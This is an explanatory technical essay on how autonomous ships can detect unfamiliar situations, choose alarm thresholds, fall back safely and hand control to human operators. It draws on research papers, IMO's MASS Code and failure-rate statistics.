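*Digital Twin-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025) describes ODDIT, a system that combines prediction with a test for unfamiliarity. ODDIT is a digital twin, a software copy of a vessel that receives the vessel's live data. One of its two neural networks uses the last 60 seconds of the vessel's motion and control settings to predict its motion over the next 60 seconds.

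The second network is an autoencoder. It compresses each predicted state into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original from them. Because it has practised only on normal operation, it should reconstruct normal states well and abnormal ones badly. ODDIT raises an alarm if the reconstruction error exceeds

T = μ + 3σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors on the training data.

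Isaku and colleagues tested ODDIT on simulations of two large cargo vessels, two underwater vehicles and a small uncrewed surface craft. For tests with position errors and currents, they generated 30 routes for each vessel involved and used 20 for training. On the other ten, they added a two-minute disturbance at a random moment, either random errors in the position readings or an increase in the current from 0.5 to 0.65 metres per second. In a separate zigzag test, they used rudder angles of 10 to 30 degrees as normal operation and 40 to 50 degrees as the disturbance.

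One of their measures, AUROC, is the probability that a random abnormal state gets a higher error score than a random normal one. It reached 99% for several vessels. The false alarm rate is more informative for a ship's operator. The table shows how often normal states would trigger an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal ones. The ranges cover different sizes of position error and normal rudder angles.

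| Vessel | Position errors | Extreme rudder angles | Stronger current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mariner (160-metre cargo ship) | 8–17% | 1–35% | Not tested |
| Container ship (175 metres) | Not tested | 11–32% | Not tested |
| Remus 100 (1.6-metre underwater vehicle) | 1–3% | 2–29% | 0.3% |
| NPS AUV (underwater vehicle) | 1–6% | Not tested | 0.01% |
| Otter (small surface craft) | 2–4% | Not tested | 0.05% |

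The near-perfect results for currents come only from the smaller craft. The two vessels that most resemble merchant ships had many more false alarms, and the worst results for both came when normal operation included 30-degree rudder angles. Isaku and colleagues explain that sharp turns resemble the disturbance. Ships make sharp turns to avoid collisions, so a false alarm could come at a bad time.

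These rates also apply to individual states, and ODDIT works with one state per second. Even a rate of 1% would mean 864 false alarms a day if each state could trigger one. A designer could require the error to stay high for ten seconds before an alarm sounds. This would remove many false alarms but delay real ones by ten seconds, in which a ship at 14 knots travels 72 metres.

The 95% threshold is not available at sea either, because finding it requires examples of abnormal states. ODDIT's working threshold of three standard deviations is set using only normal data. If the errors followed a bell curve, about 0.13% of normal states would exceed this threshold, but it can't be used to estimate how many abnormal states ODDIT would miss. Isaku and colleagues say they chose it to reduce misses while accepting a few more false alarms, but a threshold of two standard deviations would have served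 that aim better.

ODDIT did better in most comparisons than two simpler monitors, one based on the error of the motion prediction and the other on the distance between the predicted and actual states. But with stronger currents, ODDIT and the prediction error did about equally well, and each of the simpler methods beat ODDIT in one test on the Remus 100. ODDIT's potential advantage is that it can assess a forecast without waiting for the actual motion. However, the disturbances began at random moments, so no forecast could have anticipated them, and ODDIT could only project their consequences once they had begun to affect the data.

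Isaku and colleagues acknowledge that ODDIT depends on how well its training data cover normal operation, that it may need adjusting for each vessel, and that entirely new events may require retraining. It also monitors only the vessel's motion and controls, so it could not detect a diver's flag.

Its successor, ODiSAR, also estimates how uncertain its forecasts are. Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins*, tested it on a model of a ferry in a bridge simulator also used to train captains. ODiSAR reconstructs its forecasts, as ODDIT does, and repeats each forecast with dropout to see how much it varies. It then classifies each forecast as normal or abnormal, and as confident or uncertain. A confident report of abnormal behaviour can trigger an immediate response, while an uncertain one can go to a person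 for review.

With its threshold set to catch 95% of abnormal forecasts, ODiSAR correctly passed up to 96% of normal ones for the ferry. In most ferry scenarios, it classified 59–62% of forecasts as confidently normal and 33–39% as abnormal but uncertain. Few fell into the category that can trigger an immediate response, so on a real ship most alarms would have gone to a person.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

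All the methods that look for unfamiliar inputs share a weakness. The danger to the ship comes from wrong outputs, which unfamiliar inputs do not always cause. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions. In the paper's experiments on widely used datasets, the monitor that was best at spotting unfamiliar inputs was not the best at catching errors.

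Two later papers take the same view. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with camera-based aircraft landing, calls unfamiliarity at best a rough proxy for error. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, points out that networks often misclassify some of their own training images, even though those images are familiar.

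Results from ships support both parts of this argument. In the night-time competition, the networks had trained only on daytime images, so every image was unfamiliar. The organisers' system still kept about half its daytime score for moving obstacles, while the second-placed entry lost almost all of its. A monitor that detected only darkness would have treated the two systems alike. In the experiment by Müller and colleagues, the ordinary program often broke the rule in random scenarios of the kind it had trained on, where a monitor for unfamiliar inputs would not be expected to raise an alarm.

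With the earlier figures, the illustrative cargo ship's navigation system makes about 13 errors a year, 3 in the 10 exceptional encounters and 10 in the roughly 10,000 ordinary ones. A perfect detector of exceptional situations would raise 10 alarms, 7 of them in encounters that the system was handling correctly, and would catch only 3 of the 13 errors.

There are still good reasons to look for unfamiliar inputs. A developer needs examples of errors to train or test a monitor that predicts them, and has few from exceptional situations beyond those that falsification finds in a simulator. A measure of unfamiliarity needs only the training data. Hodge and colleagues add that the evidence for the system's safety no longer covers an unfamiliar input, although the input is not necessarily unsafe. An approver could reasonably want an alarm for such an input even if the network turned out to be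 right.

This suggests using both kinds of monitor, one for unfamiliar inputs and one for signs of error in familiar conditions, such as changing labels or conflicting sensors. A vision-language model, which can describe an image in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, might also recognise the flag. But each additional monitor adds false alarms. If five monitors each independently raise a false alarm in 1% of encounters, at least one will do so in 4.9% of encounters.

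### False alarms on the illustrative ship

If the cargo ship's monitor detects 90% of exceptional situations and raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary encounters, it will raise 9 real alarms and about 100 false ones in a year. Only 1 alarm in 12 is real, although the monitor classifies about 99% of encounters correctly. Since the system handles most exceptional situations correctly, only about 1 alarm in 40 would coincide with an error by the system.

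In the failure budget, the monitor could miss at most 1.4% of errors. Suppose the developer meets this limit by lowering the alarm threshold, which raises detection to 98.6% but also raises false alarms to 10%. The ship would then have about 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. Each could trigger a needless fallback, such as stopping in the path of another vessel. If each needless fallback has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a collision, they would cause 0.001 collisions a year, which alone equals the entire target for exceptional situations.

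The lower threshold is still an improvement in this example, despite causing more false alarms. Including the needless fallbacks, it reduces the expected number of collisions from 0.0036 to 0.0020 a year, which is twice the target.

### Choosing the threshold from the two kinds of harm

To decide when an alarm is worthwhile, let q be the probability, given the monitor's score, that the system is mishandling the current encounter. Let A be the reduction in the chance of a collision if the alarm is justified, and B the increase if it is needless. An alarm does more good than harm on average if

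qA > (1 − q)B, or q > B/(A + B).

On the illustrative ship, an uncorrected error leads to a collision 1% of the time and the fallback works 98% of the time, so A = 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098. If B, the danger of a needless fallback, is one in a million, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever the chance of an error exceeds about 1 in 9,800. If a needless fallback is a hundred times as dangerous as that, the threshold rises to about 1%.

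Most monitors produce a score, such as a distance or a variance, and not a probability. A developer can instead work with rates measured in tests. Suppose that lowering the threshold raises the detection rate by Δd and the false alarm rate by Δf. With three errors in exceptional situations and about 10,000 other encounters a year, the change is worthwhile if

3 × A × Δd > 10,000 × B × Δf.

With B at one in a million, Δf can be up to 2.9 times Δd. Moving from 90% to 98.6% detection, a gain of 8.6 percentage points, raises the false alarm rate by 9 points, which is well within the limit. The next table adds a third, less sensitive setting and shows the expected number of collisions a year for different values of B.

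| Detection rate | False alarm rate | B = 1 in 1,000,000 | B = 1 in 100,000 | B = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% | 0.0094 | 0.0095 | 0.0104 |
| 90% | 1% | 0.0036 | 0.0045 | 0.0135 |
| 98.6% | 10% | 0.0020 | 0.0110 | 0.1009 |

The most sensitive setting is best if a needless fallback is very safe, the middle one if it is ten times as dangerous, and the least sensitive if it is a hundred times as dangerous. No setting meets the target of 0.001. A developer therefore needs to know what the ship will do after an alarm before choosing a threshold, and making the fallback safer is one way to make a sensitive monitor practical.

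The calculation also assumes that people respond equally well however many alarms they receive, which is doubtful. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms make operators distrust a system. Murray and colleagues want to minimise calls to the shore centre, and IMO asks for as few alerts as possible, especially high-priority ones. If three alarms a day made operators careless and raised the fallback's failure rate from 2% to 10%, the most sensitive setting would lead to 0.0044 collisions a year even with B at one in a million, making it worse than the middle setting, at 0.0036.

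Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers specify a detector's false alarm rate together with its detection rate, instead of asking for a "robust" detector. A few weeks in ordinary traffic are enough to measure the false alarm rate, but the detection rate is known only for the kinds of exceptional situation that someone has tested. One practical approach is to start with the harm from false alarms. If the designer allots a tenth of the target, or 0.0001 collisions a year, to needless fallbacks, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a collision, the limit is 100 needless fallbacks a year. This corresponds to a false alarm rate of 1%, and the developer can then look for the monitor that catches the most test failures at that rate.

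## Designing the fallback and the human takeover

An alarm helps only if the ship then does something safer than carrying on. For the illustrative cargo ship, the best alarm threshold depended on how dangerous a needless fallback was, which depends on where the ship is. Stopping in mid-ocean delays the ship by an hour, while stopping in a narrow strait forces every ship behind it to steer around it.

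A large ship can take a mile or more to stop and, unlike a car, it then drifts with the wind and current. No single action is safe for a ship everywhere, so the designer has to choose among several.

### Six possible fallbacks

| Fallback | What it needs | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Engine control and enough speed to steer | Another vessel relies on the ship to keep its speed |
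| Hold position | Thrusters, or calm weather | Strong wind or current, or a busy lane |
| Hold course and speed | Clear water ahead | The unidentified object is ahead, or the ship must give way |
| Anchor | Shallow water, low speed and a suitable seabed | Cables, pipelines or traffic nearby |
| Leave the traffic lane | Working sensors and a clear way out | The sensors caused the alarm |
| Hand over to a person | Time, information and, for a remote operator, a working link | The person responds late or misunderstands the situation |

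Slowing down keeps the most options open. Going from 12 knots to 6 doubles the time before the ship reaches whatever lies ahead, and the ship can speed up again if the alarm was false. But a ship that has the right of way should keep its speed, because the other vessel plans its turn based on that speed. Most cargo ships also steer poorly below a few knots, since a rudder works only when water flows past it.

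A small ferry with thrusters that push in any direction can hold its position. A conventional cargo ship first has to stop, and international manoeuvring standards allow most ships up to 15 ship lengths for an emergency stop, or 2.4 kilometres for a 160-metre ship. It then drifts, and at one knot a ship two nautical miles upwind of a reef has two hours before it goes aground. Under COLREG, a ship that has stopped without anchoring still counts as under way and may have to give way, and IMO states in the MASS Code that autonomous ships have no privilege over conventional ones. COLREG protects a vessel "not under command", which cannot manoeuvre as the rules require, but it is unclear whether this covers a ship with a working engine and software that nobody trusts.

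Holding course surprises other mariners least. If the cameras fail in the open ocean and the radar shows nothing for 12 nautical miles, a ship at 12 knots can carry on for most of an hour while someone investigates. But holding course is the worst choice if the alarm concerns a diver's flag straight ahead.

Anchoring stops a ship from drifting, but only in shallow water. A ship with 300 metres of chain that lets out five times the depth can anchor in at most 60 metres of water. The ship also has to slow almost to a stop first, and a dragging anchor can cut a submarine cable. IMO asks that the anchor work autonomously or remotely in a fallback state, so that nobody has to be on the foredeck to release it.

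Leaving a traffic lane takes a ship much longer than pulling over takes a car. In a traffic separation scheme, ships follow one-way lanes marked on the chart, and COLREG calls for a ship leaving by the side to do so at as small an angle as practicable. From the middle of a lane three nautical miles wide, a ship that changes course by 10 degrees travels 8.6 nautical miles to reach the edge, which takes 43 minutes at 12 knots. A right-angled turn would get it there in seven and a half minutes, but the ship would cut across the traffic while relying on the system that has just raised an alarm to find a gap.

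Handing control to a person is the most flexible fallback and the hardest to time. It can also be the wrong choice, for example when attackers have broken into the remote operations centre and a handover there would give them the ship. In that case, IMO asks that the ship enter a fallback state until it can reach a secure centre, or until someone takes control from another location, such as the ship itself.

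### The Cruise accident of 2023

A sensible fallback can injure someone, as happened with a driverless taxi in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and started the fallback for that case, pulling over out of traffic. The woman was trapped under the taxi, which dragged her about six metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

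Pulling over usually protects the people in a damaged car and the drivers behind it. Here it did harm because the fallback relied on the same mistaken assessment of the accident as the rest of the software. Cruise recalled its cars and changed the software so that the cars would remain stopped after a similar collision.

One accident cannot show how often fallbacks cause harm. A ship does not pull over as a road vehicle would, but after hitting a small boat it faces a similar choice. Holding position may mean running its propeller or thrusters beside people in the water, while switching them off may let the ship drift onto those people. The designer needs a separate response for a suspected collision, and the software should not start it on the basis of a single classification.

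### Fallback, contingency and override in the MASS Code

IMO does not prescribe particular fallback states, but the designers should be able to test how the ship enters and leaves each one they define. The fallback response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. The company has to assess the risk of each fallback state, and that risk must not be intolerable. Depending on the result, the ship may need several independent fallback states available at any time. If it has several, the ship's record should state the order in which the ship tries them.

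The ship should notify the people responsible when it enters a fallback state, and raise an alert if it needs to enter one but cannot. If the ship's condition goes beyond what the fallback state can handle, a contingency plan applies, which may involve help from shore or suspending the operation.

The Code uses "fallback state" inconsistently. The chapter on the operational context distinguishes it from a degraded state, in which the ship is still within its envelope. Under the chapter on system design, systems should recover from failures and continue "at a reduced performance level (fallback state)". The ship that continues on radar in fog is therefore in a degraded state under the first chapter but seems to be in a fallback state under the second, which would call for an alert and a separate risk assessment. The second passage may refer only to individual systems, but a company should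 settle the meaning with the Administration before it counts how often its ship falls back.

A second difficulty is that a monitor could raise an alarm about the diver's flag without the Code's definition requiring a fallback. A ship should enter a fallback state when it leaves its envelope, but the flag may not violate any of the envelope's limits. The designer can close this gap by adding a condition on the monitor's alarms to the envelope, for instance by requiring that no alarm about an unidentified object remain unresolved for more than 30 seconds.

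People must also be able to override the navigation system from any place where they can control navigation. The override should be simple, immediate, and independent of the navigation system. When control moves between the ship and a remote centre, both should show who has it, and exactly one place should have control at all times.

### Simple controllers and command filters

The learned program that caused the alarm is a poor choice for carrying out the fallback. One solution, called a Simplex architecture, is to add a second, simple controller whose behaviour engineers can verify mathematically. The learned program steers in ordinary conditions, and a switch gives control to the simple controller when trouble appears.

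The switch has to act while the simple controller can still save the ship. Suppose a ship at 12 knots (6.2 metres per second) needs 1,200 metres to stop, the switch takes 10 seconds, and the ship should stay 300 metres from an obstacle. The switch must then act at least

6.2 × 10 + 1,200 + 300 ≈ 1,560 metres

away. If the learned program keeps control until the obstacle is 1,000 metres ahead, the simple controller cannot stop in time, however carefully engineers have verified it.

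A command filter leaves the learned program in control but checks each order before it reaches the engine or rudder. One common type of rule lets a ship approach an obstacle more slowly the closer it gets:

closing speed ≤ k × (distance − minimum distance).

The constant k determines how early the ship slows down. If the minimum distance is 500 metres and k is 0.01 per second, the filter lets the ship keep its full speed until it is about 1,120 metres away, then requires it to decelerate at 0.062 metres per second squared. A ship that needs 1,200 metres to stop can manage only about a quarter of that deceleration, so the filter would have approved a command that no later command could correct. With k at 0.0025, the ship starts slowing at almost 3,000 metres and must be down to 7.3 knots by 2,000 metres, a deceleration it can manage. A filter therefore has to use an accurate model of how the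 ship handles.

Sometimes every available command breaks a rule, as when a ship has to hold its course for one vessel and turn for another. A filter that blocks every rule-breaking command then leaves the ship with no command, so the designer has to rank the rules or specify a default command.

Both architectures protect less well against wrong labels than against bad manoeuvres. If a filter requires 100 metres from a diver's flag but the camera network labels the flag a buoy, the filter will approve a course that passes 50 metres away. A more robust filter would ignore the label and keep 100 metres from every small object that is not on the chart. The ship would make more detours, but it would keep its distance from the flag even if the network had never learned to recognise one, as long as the network detected an object there.

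*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Proma and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the rules during the voyage. Its method, SAVE, describes traffic as a set of situations, such as "no small vessels, many large ones, collision close". It uses data to estimate the probability that each situation leads to another or to a failure, then calculates the chance of a failure within the next 50 situations. If that chance is too high, SAVE marks the worst situation as one to avoid and recalculates.

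A fixed controller broke the limits in 20 variants of a simplified ship simulation. SAVE met them in 14 of those variants, in practice by making a crash stop. But the limits were very loose. The chance of a near-collision within 50 situations had to be under 95%, which a ship could satisfy with a 5.8% chance in each situation. The method also assumes that the ship can stop before it enters the situation it is meant to avoid. The experiment shows that software can revise such a plan during operation, but a real ship would need far stricter limits.

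### Why three networks can be wrong together

Another protective architecture uses three networks and accepts the label that at least two of them choose. If each is wrong with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

Suppose each network mislabels 1 in 1,000 objects in ordinary encounters. Their training data come from the same collection, which lacks one kind of object, and each network mislabels that kind 90% of the time. A ship has 10,000 encounters a year, 10 of them with the missing kind. On average, each network is wrong in 0.19% of encounters. Putting that average into the formula suggests that the majority will be wrong in about 1 in 93,000 encounters, or once every nine years.

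The table shows the actual result of applying the formula separately to each group. This assumes that networks that misclassify an object all choose the same wrong label.

| Errors per year | 9,990 ordinary encounters | 10 encounters with the missing kind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 9.99 | 9.00 | 18.99 |
| Majority of three | 0.03 | 9.72 | 9.75 |

The true figure is almost ten errors a year, 90 times the estimate. Voting removes nearly all the ordinary errors, but it slightly increases errors on the missing kind, because when each network is usually wrong, the majority is wrong even more often. The networks in this example fail together only because the same encounters are hard for all of them, not because one network influences another.

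The ship could treat any disagreement between the three networks as an alarm instead of taking a vote. This would flag about 2.7 of the 10 encounters with the missing kind, but would also cause about 30 false alarms a year. In the other 7.3 encounters, all three networks would agree on the wrong label. Catching those requires a layer with different gaps, such as a model trained on far more varied data.

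### Vision-language models as a fallback

A vision-language model is trained on a vast number of pictures and texts from the internet, so its training data probably includes divers' flags. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) let such models choose a fallback manoeuvre for a small research ferry in a sheltered Norwegian harbour.

When an alarm sounds, the system takes one picture from the forward camera, and a conventional maritime network marks the water in it. The software then draws up to 15 short, straight tracks that stay on the water and clear of its edges, and numbers them on the picture. The vision-language model describes the hazard, what it implies and what to do, then picks a track number, or zero to hold position. If it takes too long or gives an invalid answer, the ferry holds position. The model can still pick a poor track, but it cannot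 add one that runs ashore.

Christensen and colleagues tested this on 40 scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. They used an image generator to add the fires and signs to real photographs. At least 11 people rated each scene, and a track counted as acceptable if 60% of them accepted it. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5, ran three times on each scene, and the majority choice counted.

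| Method | Acceptable choice | 95% interval | Among the best choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning setting | 68% | 52–80% | 48% |
| Take the track furthest to starboard | 50% | 35–65% | 13% |
| Always hold position | 45% | 31–60% | 38% |

The model did better than the simple rules, but the intervals overlap. Christensen and colleagues also picked this model because it scored highest of about 20 versions on the same 40 scenes, so luck probably raised its score a little. The result for holding position may be the most useful for a designer. In more than half the scenes, the raters did not accept stopping, even for a slow ferry with good thrusters in sheltered water.

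Despite their broad training, the models often missed the hazards that matter most here. Christensen and colleagues had another language model score how well each answer described the scene. The lowest-scoring quarter of all answers included 64% of those about divers' flags and 30% of those about people in the water, but only 1% of those about fires. A typical mistake was to call the flag a buoy. The flags were the blue and white international kind, mounted on an unusual blue buoy, so results might differ for the red and white flag.

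Christensen and colleagues simulated the outcome of each choice in the fire scenes. After a minute at one knot, the model's tracks took the ferry an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire, while keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer. Holding position left the distance unchanged, so the model's advantage over stopping was small, and in the worst scene its track took the ferry slightly closer to the fire.

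A typical answer took 16 seconds. A faster setting took about 7 seconds and gave an acceptable choice in 60% of scenes. Five runs on the water with a diver's flag used a slower setting that took about 30 seconds. In that time, a ferry at one knot covers 15 metres and a ship at 12 knots covers 185. The runs showed that the parts worked together, from the alarm to an operator's takeover with a joystick. They did not test detection, because a person raised each alarm by hand.

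OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced the models in this study with several stronger generations, which may recognise more flags and answer faster. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the best model available in late 2026. Other limits do not depend on the model. The system looked only ahead, and it made a single choice without revising it. It also reached the models over an internet connection, so a lost link would cut off both the model and the remote operator. Christensen and colleagues suggest smaller models that could run on board.

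Takeover by joystick may not be "immediate", because the ferry shifts gradually from automatic commands to the operator's to avoid a jolt. At the start, it adds the whole automatic command to half of the operator's. If the software orders full thrust to starboard and the operator orders full thrust to port, the result is half thrust to starboard. The operator's command outweighs the automatic one only after a third of the transition. A smooth transition is reasonable when the operator and software agree, but an operator who overrides a dangerous manoeuvre needs the automatic command to stop at once.

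### The time budget for a takeover

A takeover is safe only if everything it involves fits into the time available:

detection + takeover + manoeuvre ≤ time from first possible detection to collision.

The person must be in control before the last moment at which a manoeuvre can still prevent the collision. At 12 knots, a ship covers about 120 metres in 20 seconds and one nautical mile in five minutes.

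Seated operators can react fairly quickly, but not instantly. Christensen and colleagues cite early experiments by Shyshova and colleagues (2024) on highly automated inland vessels, in which takeovers could need more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) put 32 people, some navigators and some video game players, in charge of simulated vessels. Each participant handled two emergencies, one in which the automation detected the problem and handed over control, and one in which the participant had to notice it. Participants performed worse when they had 20 seconds to act rather than 60, when they supervised three vessels rather than one, and when they had no decision-support software. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall.

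Watching for 30 minutes instead of 5 affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. This is mildly reassuring, although a watch at sea usually lasts four hours or more. Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, also found that available time mattered most, followed by task complexity and whether the operator had advance warning. Boredom mattered only in combination with available time. The two papers share several authors and very similar conditions, so they probably describe the same experiment and do not confirm each other.

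People elsewhere on board need minutes to take over. For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 ship's masters about being called to the bridge by a junior officer, which for the master resembles being called to take over from an autonomous system. The masters said that in an emergency they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation. About one in five said five minutes, and the longest answer was ten. More experienced masters did not give shorter times.

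In the most stressful cases the masters remembered, they had needed 3.1 minutes on average and had 8.1 available. That is a comfortable margin, but the averages don't show how small it was in the worst cases. The figures are also estimates from memory. They apply more directly to plans such as the unmanned bridge of the Polaris ore carrier than to remote operation, because a remote operator does not have to climb stairs to the bridge.

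The next table shows the minimum distance at which the monitor must first detect a stationary hazard. It assumes that the monitor then takes 30 seconds to raise an alarm and that the manoeuvre must begin half a nautical mile from the hazard.

| Takeover time | Distance needed at 12 knots (nautical miles) | Distance needed at 6 knots (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 1 minute | 0.80 | 0.65 |
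| 2.9 minutes | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| 10 minutes | 2.60 | 1.55 |

Radar can detect a large ship well beyond these distances, although they double if that ship is approaching head-on at the same speed. The diver's flag is much harder to detect. In a 1,920-pixel-wide camera image with a 60-degree view, a flag half a metre high is ten pixels high only when the camera is within about 90 metres of it. A ship at 12 knots covers that distance in 15 seconds. No takeover in these studies would be fast enough, and the ship could not stop or turn in time either. A lens with ten times the magnification extends the distance to about 900 metres, or two and a half minutes, but it covers only a narrow strip of sea at a time. A human takeover is no protection against hazards this small, so the ship has to rely on low speed near the coast and on staying away from known dive sites.

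### Are people always ready to take over?

Under IMO's Code, the people responsible should "always be able and prepared to take over" without risk to the outcome of the task, and should have ample time and enough information to understand the situation first. The takeover studies suggest that people are able and prepared to take over only when they have that time and information. Even a well-trained, attentive person who needs three minutes to take over is not prepared for an emergency that leaves 60 seconds.

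The provision therefore makes more sense as a limit on the design than as a description of how quickly people respond. The company can measure how long its own operators take, then allow the software to navigate only where the ship will detect hazards early enough for them to respond. It should plan for slow responses as well as average ones. If the masters in the survey by Wróbel and colleagues are typical, three minutes would be too short for about one in five operators.

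The person taking over can be short of information as well as time. In their most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters found the junior officer's explanation effective, while only 18 found the bridge alarms effective and 11 found them no help. On an autonomous ship there may be no officer to ask. The operators in the trials by Christensen and colleagues wanted short messages on the camera picture, because they lost time looking between the picture and a map. They also needed a constant, obvious sign of whether they or the software had control.

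A human operator who responds in time may still not improve the decision. *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* (Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can happen. An operator under time pressure may approve decisions without being able to assess them ("rubber-stamping"). An expert may also give an automated system's output too much weight, even when it contradicts their own judgement. Either operator would probably accept a display that labels the diver's flag a buoy. The paper makes a conceptual argument and has no new data on operators, but it identifies a weakness in counting a human supervisor as an independent layer.

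### One operator, several ships

Much of the economic case for remote operation depends on one person supervising several ships. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that this works acceptably in realistic conditions. In an experiment, Veitch and colleagues found that supervising even three ships was harder than supervising one.

With the middle alarm threshold, the illustrative cargo ship raises about 110 alarms a year. If each alarm occupies the operator for ten minutes, one ship takes up roughly 0.2% of the operator's time. If the operator supervises ten such ships, the chance that they are already busy with another ship when an alarm sounds is about 2%, as large as the entire failure rate that the earlier budget allowed for the fallback. With the more sensitive threshold, each ship raises about 1,000 alarms a year and the chance rises to roughly 16%.

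This assumes that the ships raise their alarms independently. A fog bank can affect several ships on the same route, a faulty update can affect every ship, and a satellite outage can cut off the whole fleet. The operator would then be least available when the most ships needed help. IMO asks that remote centres be able to pass alerts for selected ships to another workstation, which helps if that workstation is staffed. It also asks that a ship's machinery support the ship's fallback states when the link is down.

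The first step of a fallback should therefore not need a person. When an alarm sounds, the illustrative ship could begin slowing from 12 knots to 6 while it calls the operator, unless a vessel close behind makes slowing dangerous. If it slows steadily over three minutes, it covers 0.45 nautical miles instead of 0.6. If nobody has taken control by then, it moves to the next fallback for that stretch of water. In the open ocean it might stop and drift, and near a shallow coast it might anchor away from charted cables. In a strait it might follow the lane slowly to the next exit, since stopping would block the ships behind. An operator who recognises a false alarm can cancel the slowdown within a minute. This makes a needless fallback less dangerous, so the ship can use a more sensitive monitor.

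## Measuring whether the tolerance is met

The tolerance for the illustrative cargo ship is at most 0.001 collisions a year from exceptional situations. To stay within that limit, its monitor can miss at most 1.4% of errors and its fallback can fail in at most 2% of alerted cases. A company can calculate these figures before the ship leaves the yard, but checking them is hard because it requires counting failures, which are rare on a ship that meets the target.

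### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet's true rate is λ collisions per ship-year, and the collisions are independent of one another. The probability of no collisions in n ship-years is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of λ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

upper limit ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To bring the limit down to 0.001, a fleet needs about 3,000 ship-years without a collision, or 300 years for ten ships. If one collision happens in that time, the condition becomes e^(−λn)(1 + λn) = 0.05, which gives λn ≈ 4.7 and raises the requirement to about 4,700 ship-years. Testing against the ship's whole allowance of 0.002 collisions a year, which also covers ordinary encounters and equipment faults, would halve these figures.

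A fleet whose true collision rate is 0.001 per ship-year has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 ship-years without a collision, so a fleet that is just safe enough will nearly always fail the test. A fleet ten times safer passes about 74% of the time.

Short records can also make a dangerous ship look safe. Ten ships collect 50 ship-years in five years. If each ship averages 0.02 collisions a year, ten times the whole allowance, there is still a 37% chance that none of them will collide in that time. Even if 100 ships sailed under the MASS Code without a collision for the four years before IMO hopes to make it mandatory, the upper limit on the collision rate would be 0.0075 per ship per year, nearly four times the allowance.

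### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers had this problem long before autonomous ships. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered systems such as flight controls, which may need a failure rate below one in a billion hours. By the rule of three, verifying that rate by testing one system would take about 340,000 years without a failure. The cargo ship's target, one collision in 8.8 million hours, is over a hundred times less strict, but a small fleet still could not log enough hours to verify it.

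Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that someone who knows only that a system has run for a certain time without failure should give it only even odds of running that long again without failure. Fifty ship-years without failure would justify even odds of fifty more.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same statistics to cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take the same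 fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. The same precision for the cargo ship would take 96,000 ship-years.

An approver can ask for a lower confidence level. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for vehicle components. At that level, the cargo ship's requirement falls to about 700 ship-years, which would still take ten ships 70 years. A fleet exactly at the limit would also pass half the time.

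### Passing a benchmark of 55 scenarios

Developers can run far more encounters in a simulator than at sea. MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (October 2026) described a test campaign at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, in which Robosys's navigation software went through 55 benchmark traffic scenarios from DNV. The scenarios covered head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters with one or more vessels, and whether the software resumed its route afterwards. MARIN scored the software on safety, predictability and compliance with COLREG. It also tested the software in dense traffic based on AIS records, near the shore, among fishing vessels and in randomly generated encounters.

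The article gives no scores and does not mention whether the software passed all 55 scenarios. The word "validates" in its headline is premature, because MARIN is still developing the testbed and plans to use it to validate collision avoidance systems only once it is mature.

Even if some software passed all 55 scenarios, 55 would be far too few to show that it meets the failure budget. If it fails a random encounter with probability p, the chance of passing 55 random encounters is (1 − p)^55. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence limit on p of 5.3%, or 530 failures in 10,000 encounters a year. The failure budget allowed about one error in 3,300 ordinary encounters. Demonstrating this would take about 9,900 random encounters without an error, roughly a year of the ship's traffic, and a simulator could run that many.

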